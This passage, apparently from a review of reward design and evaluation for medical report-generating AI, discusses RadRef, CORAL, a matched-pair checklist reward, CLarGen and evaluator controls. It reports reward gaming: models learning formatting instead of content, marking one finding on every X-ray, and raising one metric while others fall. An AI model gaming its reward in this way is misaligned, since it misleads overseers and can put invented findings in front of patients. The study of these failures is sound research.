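| The other radiologist | 65.6% | 62.7% | 71.0% | 57.5% |

RadRef did about as well on omissions as the metrics that had a reference, but no better than guessing on false findings. CRIMSON, which never receives the image, was right on false findings three times out of four. Its reference is a radiologist's reading of the X-ray, which is evidently a better guide to false claims than MedGemma's reading.

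RadRef's scores do depend on the image, since their agreement with the radiologists fell when the team scored reports against other patients' X-rays. But agreement also depends heavily on the image model, and was 43.3% on ReXVal with a much smaller version of MedGemma. That version gave an average probability of 0.75 to findings that the candidate report asserted and the reference report denied, so it would have rated many invented findings as likely. Even with the recommended version, 23.4% of radiologists' own reports scored lower than an empty report, which scores zero.

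The 69 findings also don't include side or severity, so RadRef would not distinguish a left effusion from a right one. Schwartz and colleagues tested RadRef only as a metric. If it were used as a training reward, a report generator could learn the image model's mistakes, particularly if both came from the same model.

### Rewarding answers that change with the image

Zafar and colleagues kept the correct answers and added a separate reward for using the image. In July 2026 they described CORAL, a version of Qwen2.5-VL that they trained on medical questions with GRPO and this reward:

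$$R = [\text{the answer is correct}] + 0.5\,[\text{the answer changes when the image is replaced}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The replacement image is the most similar one in the training pool that has a different correct answer. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times and can earn at most 1, while a model that answers correctly and then changes its answer when the image is replaced earns 1.5.

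The second term does not check whether the new answer is right, so a wrong answer earns more if it changes than if it stays the same. The original answer may also still have been right for some replacement images. The paper describes a requirement that the two images have different answers, but not that they have the same question, and some pairs had the maximum similarity of 1.00.

The results on 400 test questions are mixed:

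| Test | Before training | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the right image | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| Wrong with the right image but correct with a scrambled one | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Same answer after scrambling the image | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Accuracy with no image | 34.5% | 50.8% |
| Accuracy lost when a grey image replaces the right one | 13.0 points | 12.3 points |

The first two rows show clear improvements, but the other three are no evidence that the model depends more on the image. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the third row is unfavourable and call the method useful but incomplete. Three of the four test benchmarks also supplied training questions, and the team did not train a copy without the second term, so ordinary extra training may explain part of the gain.

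Nobody has tested this reward on reports, where it would be easier to exploit because a model could change its output by rewording the sentences about normal findings. A version for reports would have to check that the findings changed in the right direction.

### A reward that a blind answer cannot win

The checklist study by Vosoughi and colleagues (October 2026) does check the direction. It uses matched pairs of X-rays from CheXpert Plus whose labels differ on one finding, so a report sentence such as "No pleural effusion" agrees with one X-ray's label and contradicts the other's. The model in training (Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters) fills in a checklist of 12 findings without receiving the sentence. The checker, a fixed copy of the original model, then judges the sentence from the checklist without receiving the X-ray.

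GRPO compares 16 checklists for the same X-ray. Each checklist earns 1 if the checker's judgment agrees with the label and 0 if it doesn't. A model that writes the same checklist for both X-rays averages 0.5, whatever the checklist contains. Reporting an effusion for every patient therefore doesn't increase the average reward, although it does raise the score under label F1.

The first design gave any badly formatted checklist a score of zero, and the model learned to format checklists correctly. The share of invalid checklists fell from 8.4% to 0.4%, but the number of findings marked present barely changed, and the X-rays were not detectably easier to tell apart from their checklists. The team then used software to repair formatting errors before scoring.

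The final version had three training runs. To measure discrimination, the team added the share of sentences accepted for the X-ray they fit to the share rejected for the other X-ray, and subtracted 100%. A false alarm is the rejection of a sentence that agrees with the label. On 273 pairs from new patients, the results were:

| Checker | Discrimination before training | Gain | Change in false alarms | Upper bound of that change |
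|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule that compares the checklist entry with the sentence | 3.3% | +12.6 | -2.7 | +1.9 |
| MedGemma, not used in training | 2.2% | +11.8 | +3.4 | +8.8 |
| The checker used in training | 4.0% | +6.6 | +6.8 | +11.2 |

Changes are in percentage points. The team had set a limit in advance: for the first two checkers, the upper bound on false alarms could not exceed 5 points. Only the fixed rule met this criterion, so the team classified the result as a trade-off, not a success.

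The measured gain also depended on how each checker treated findings left blank on the model's checklist. After training, the three versions of the model listed an average of 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 of the 12 findings. Software marked every blank as absent during training, but the tests used the checklists as written. When the team filled in the blanks on a separate set of validation pairs, the gain rose from 3.8 to 6.0 points with the checker used in training and fell from 7.0 to 3.1 points with MedGemma. The difference between these two changes is statistically clear, although neither change is clear on its own.

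When the checklist did not mention effusion, eight checking models accepted a "no pleural effusion" statement that matched the label in 1% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Penalising findings left off the checklist made the model being trained list all 12, but did not detectably improve its ability to tell present findings from absent ones.

The results for single findings show that a model can improve at discrimination and still invent more findings. Detection of pleural effusion rose from 7% to 67% after training, but the model also marked an effusion on 47% of X-rays without one, up from 1%. If 40.4% of patients had an effusion, as in the Stanford reports, about four in five of the model's effusion claims would have been right before training and about half afterwards. This is only an illustration, because matched pairs are not typical patients. False claims of consolidation fell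 from 82% to 39%, and false claims of edema fell from 70% to 48%.

Two of the three runs marked an enlarged heart on every X-ray. The reward neither favours nor penalises giving the same answer every time. The model hardly ever marked a pneumothorax or a fracture. It learns from GRPO only when the checklists in a group, all for the same X-ray, earn different rewards. This happened in 42% to 48% of groups for effusion and edema, but in 2% to 4% for pneumothorax, fractures and lung lesions.

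Qwen2.5-VL, trained once with the same method, showed no detectable gain and ended up listing a single finding. Training a model directly on the labels produced a gain of 15.1 points in a single run, compared with 9.7 points for the reward. Software extracted all the labels from the reports, and in this collection report labels can differ greatly from what radiologists see on the images.

In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, rewarding only the model's notes on each region of the X-ray worked better than rewarding only the final report, and rewarding both worked best on most metrics. When only the notes were rewarded, nothing controlled how the model summed them up in the report.

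### Detecting findings before writing

A different repair leaves the reward alone and changes the program. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues designed CLarGen to stop stock phrases from crowding out what the image encoder has picked up. It has three stages:

1. A classifier looks for 18 findings in the CT scan. It has a separate query for each finding, which gathers evidence from the relevant parts of the scan, and its training gives extra weight to rare findings.
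2. A search program picks five reports from the training set. It prefers reports that resemble the scan, agree with the classifier and together cover every finding with a probability of at least 50%.
3. MedGemma, without further training, writes the report from the list of findings, the five reports and details such as age and sex. It does not receive the scan.

The report produced after the third stage includes 88% of the findings that the first-stage classifier correctly detects. When the team instead fine-tuned two language models directly on the same image features, the models' reports contained only 31% and 40% of those findings.

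But 84% of the classifier's false findings reach the report too. The prompt encourages this, because it presents the classifier's output as "Expert Findings" and forbids contradicting it. The reference reports average 3.43 of the 18 findings per scan. From that figure and the share of findings each system missed, we can work out how many of its claims had support:

| System | Findings per scan | Also in the reference | Not in the reference |
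|---|---|---|---|
| CLarGen | 5.25 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Llama with image features | 1.97 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Qwen with image features | 1.51 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

CLarGen finds at least twice as many of the reference's findings as the other two, but makes more than three times as many unsupported claims, which are likely inventions. A higher threshold for the classifier might give a better balance.

Details in CLarGen's reports can also come from the wrong patient. The classifier supplies only the names of findings, so their size, position and extent must come from the five borrowed reports or from MedGemma's general knowledge. In the paper's showcase example, the reference and CLarGen's report get the same label, although the reference describes a 21 mm consolidation at the base of the left lung and CLarGen's report describes consolidation in both lungs, from the base to the top.

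Label F1 favours CLarGen's design because the classifier trains on the same 18 labels that the score counts. Broken ribs and pneumothorax are not among them, so missing one does not lower the score. Three other language models confirmed CLarGen's lead when they extracted the labels, but they used the same 18 definitions. Better support comes from Gemini 2.5, which compared whole reports with their references and rated CLarGen highest on every clinical criterion. Only a radiologist looking at the scans could tell how many of the three unsupported findings per scan are real.

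### Controls an evaluator can add now

An evaluator can detect many of these faults without a new metric or a new training method.

The first control is to score reports with a held-out metric from a different family than the reward. Gundersen and colleagues found that a RadGraph F1 reward raised that score and lowered every other score, so a paper that reported only RadGraph F1 would have shown a small improvement. RadCliQ is a poor check on such a reward because RadGraph F1 is one of its components. A metric also stops being held out once developers use it to choose checkpoints. The software package by Xu and colleagues includes statistical significance tests for such comparisons.

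A few lines of code can measure length and repetition. Truncation shows up as a lower average word count than in the reference reports, padding as a high share of sentences repeated within a report, and template collapse as a high share of patients receiving the most common report.

Scoring a normal template shows what a program can score without the image. Corbière and colleagues built their templates only from normal reports in the training set, so the test reports did not influence the wording. For CT-RATE, they grouped normal reports with similar wording and took the most frequent text from the largest group, which held 955 of the 2,198 normal training reports. For abdominal scans, they removed lines about organs that only one sex has, so the same text could be used for every patient. Scoring an empty report as well shows how much of the template's score comes from its normal statements.

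Swapping images tests whether the program's output follows the scan. The choice of replacement image matters, and so does how the output changes. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced X-rays with ones that had the opposite answer, and one model answered yes to every question whichever image it was given. Another changed its answers, but not in line with the labels, so counting changes alone would have overstated how well it read the images. For reports, an evaluator can generate text from another patient's X-ray and score it against both patients' reference reports. The text should agree less with the original patient's reference and more with the other patient's.

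Radiologists should read a random sample of reports with the images in front of them. Kontogeorgis and colleagues had their readers grade the original report by the same rules as the generated ones, which shows how often the reference is wrong. Schwartz and colleagues also hid which report was which and randomised the order. Each report needs more than one reader, because their two radiologists' error counts agreed poorly (an intraclass correlation of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement). A small sample can still miss rare invented details. If none of 100 reports contains a particular one, its true rate could be as high as 3%.
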